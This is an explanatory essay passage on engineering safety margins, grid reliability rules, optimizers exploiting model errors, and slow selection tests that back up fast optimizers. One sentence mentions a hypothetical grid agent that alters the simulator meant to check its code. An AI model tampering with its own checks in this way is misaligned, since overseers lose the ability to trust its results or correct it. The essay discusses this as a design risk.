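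The 930 MW reserve in the earlier example depends on the assumption that shortfalls follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 MW. If the standard deviation is really 500 MW, the chance of a shortage is about 3.1%, three times the accepted risk. An error in the shape of the curve is harder to notice. Under the bell curve, a shortfall of 1,600 MW or more comes about once in 3.6 years. Under a curve with the same average and standard deviation but fatter tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), it comes about once every two weeks. The risk of a shortfall above 930 MW is similar under the two curves (1% and 1.4%), so planners who checked only whether shortages were roughly as common as expected could easily miss the difference.

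Optimization can make such errors worse. Suppose there are 100 plans for running the grid, each with a true risk of 2%, and the limit is 1%. A model with random errors might underestimate the risk of five plans enough to approve them. A person picking a plan at random would probably pick one that the model correctly rejects, and would look for another. An optimizer searches all 100 and always ends up with one of the five. The mortgage investors in Lehman and colleagues' example made a similar mistake when they optimized against a faulty model of defaults.

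Designers can give large losses extra weight, even when they seem improbable. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman and Girvan (2002) studied a model like that of Zhou and colleagues, in which a forest owner places firebreaks to maximize average yield. When they added risk aversion to the objective, disastrous fires became far less frequent. The new layout still depended on how accurately the possible dangers had been listed, but avoiding total ruin left more room for mistakes in that list.

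### When people loosen the rule

A safety margin that works can look wasteful. As Dr. Drang points out, a long run of successes leads some engineers to suspect that past designs were too conservative, and the people who write codes have to weigh this against the case for leaving the safety factor alone. The suspicion is sometimes right, since a factor of 5 wastes steel if a factor of 4 would protect people just as well. But if failures are rare enough, a few decades without one provide little evidence either way.

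The N−1 rule has exceptions. In *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013), FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved a version that lets planners, "in limited circumstances", cut off customers after a single failure, even customers whose supply didn't run through the broken equipment. According to NERC, FERC had sent back earlier versions the year before. Some exceptions are reasonable, since a second line to a remote village might use far more resources than preventing an occasional blackout there would justify. But they make the margin depend on regulators continuing to reject weaker versions, and companies can save money by proposing them again.

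An optimizer with access to the rule may also loosen it, as in Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical grid agent, which alters the simulator meant to check its code. This has happened in medicine. Paul Brand, a doctor who treated people unable to feel pain, helped develop gloves and socks that warned the wearer of dangerous pressure or heat. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again.

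### A slow test behind a fast optimizer

Gwern Branwen tells this story in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* to explain why pain has to hurt and why people can't turn it off. Branwen proposes more generally that a fast optimizer, which works on convenient measures and may be wrong, should be checked by a slower test of whether the system survives or succeeds. Such a test could make up for a gap in the designers' constraints, because a system can fail it for reasons nobody foresaw.

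In the essay's main example from AI, DeepMind researchers trained 30 agents to play a team game in which each side tries to capture the other's flag. Within a match, each agent learned from frequent internal rewards, such as points for picking up a flag. An agent that learned only from these could have collected points while its team lost, so after the matches the researchers replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more. The copies inherited the internal rewards that had led to winning. Selecting agents by match results is slower, and each result gives very little information because one win or loss reflects thousands of decisions, but an agent can't improve its result by misjudging its own play.

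This correction works only if other candidates survive. When an agent in the game learned the wrong lesson, the researchers discarded it and 29 others remained. The survivors must also pass on whatever made them succeed. Branwen doubts that companies can do this well, because a new division seldom reproduces the qualities of its parent. He concludes that selection among companies is weak. In an engineered system, someone also has to decide what counts as failing the test, and that criterion can be as mistaken as any other objective.

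When there is only one system, waiting for failures reveals a hidden flaw too late. If a flaw has a 1% chance each year of destroying any system that has it, then among 1,000 separate companies with the flaw, about ten will fail in the first year, and the other 990 or so can investigate. A single system with the flaw has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, so two decades of safe operation hardly distinguish it from a system without the flaw, and the first clear evidence of the flaw is the system's destruction. Running 1,000 copies wouldn't help if the same event would trigger the flaw in all of them at once.

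Designers can learn from a failure if the system recovers. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, Portugal restored power in about 12 hours and Spain in about 16, and 49 experts then spent months finding out what had gone wrong. Their recommendations include a defence plan that responds to fast changes in voltage. Britain's regulator also called for a review of the reserve rule after the 2019 blackout. If a system can't be allowed to fail even once, designers have to learn from sources such as trials on isolated parts, simulated failures and near misses.

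Google tests new versions of Autopilot this way. They run first on recorded data, then alongside the real system without controlling anything, and then on a few jobs in one cluster, so that other clusters can take over the work if the new version fails. Near misses do even less damage, but someone has to notice them and act in time. About ten minutes before the British blackout, the wind farm's voltage controls became unstable in the same way, but the farm did not shut down. Its operator already knew from simulations that the controls might malfunction at full capacity, and had scheduled a software update for 13 August, four days after the lightning struck.
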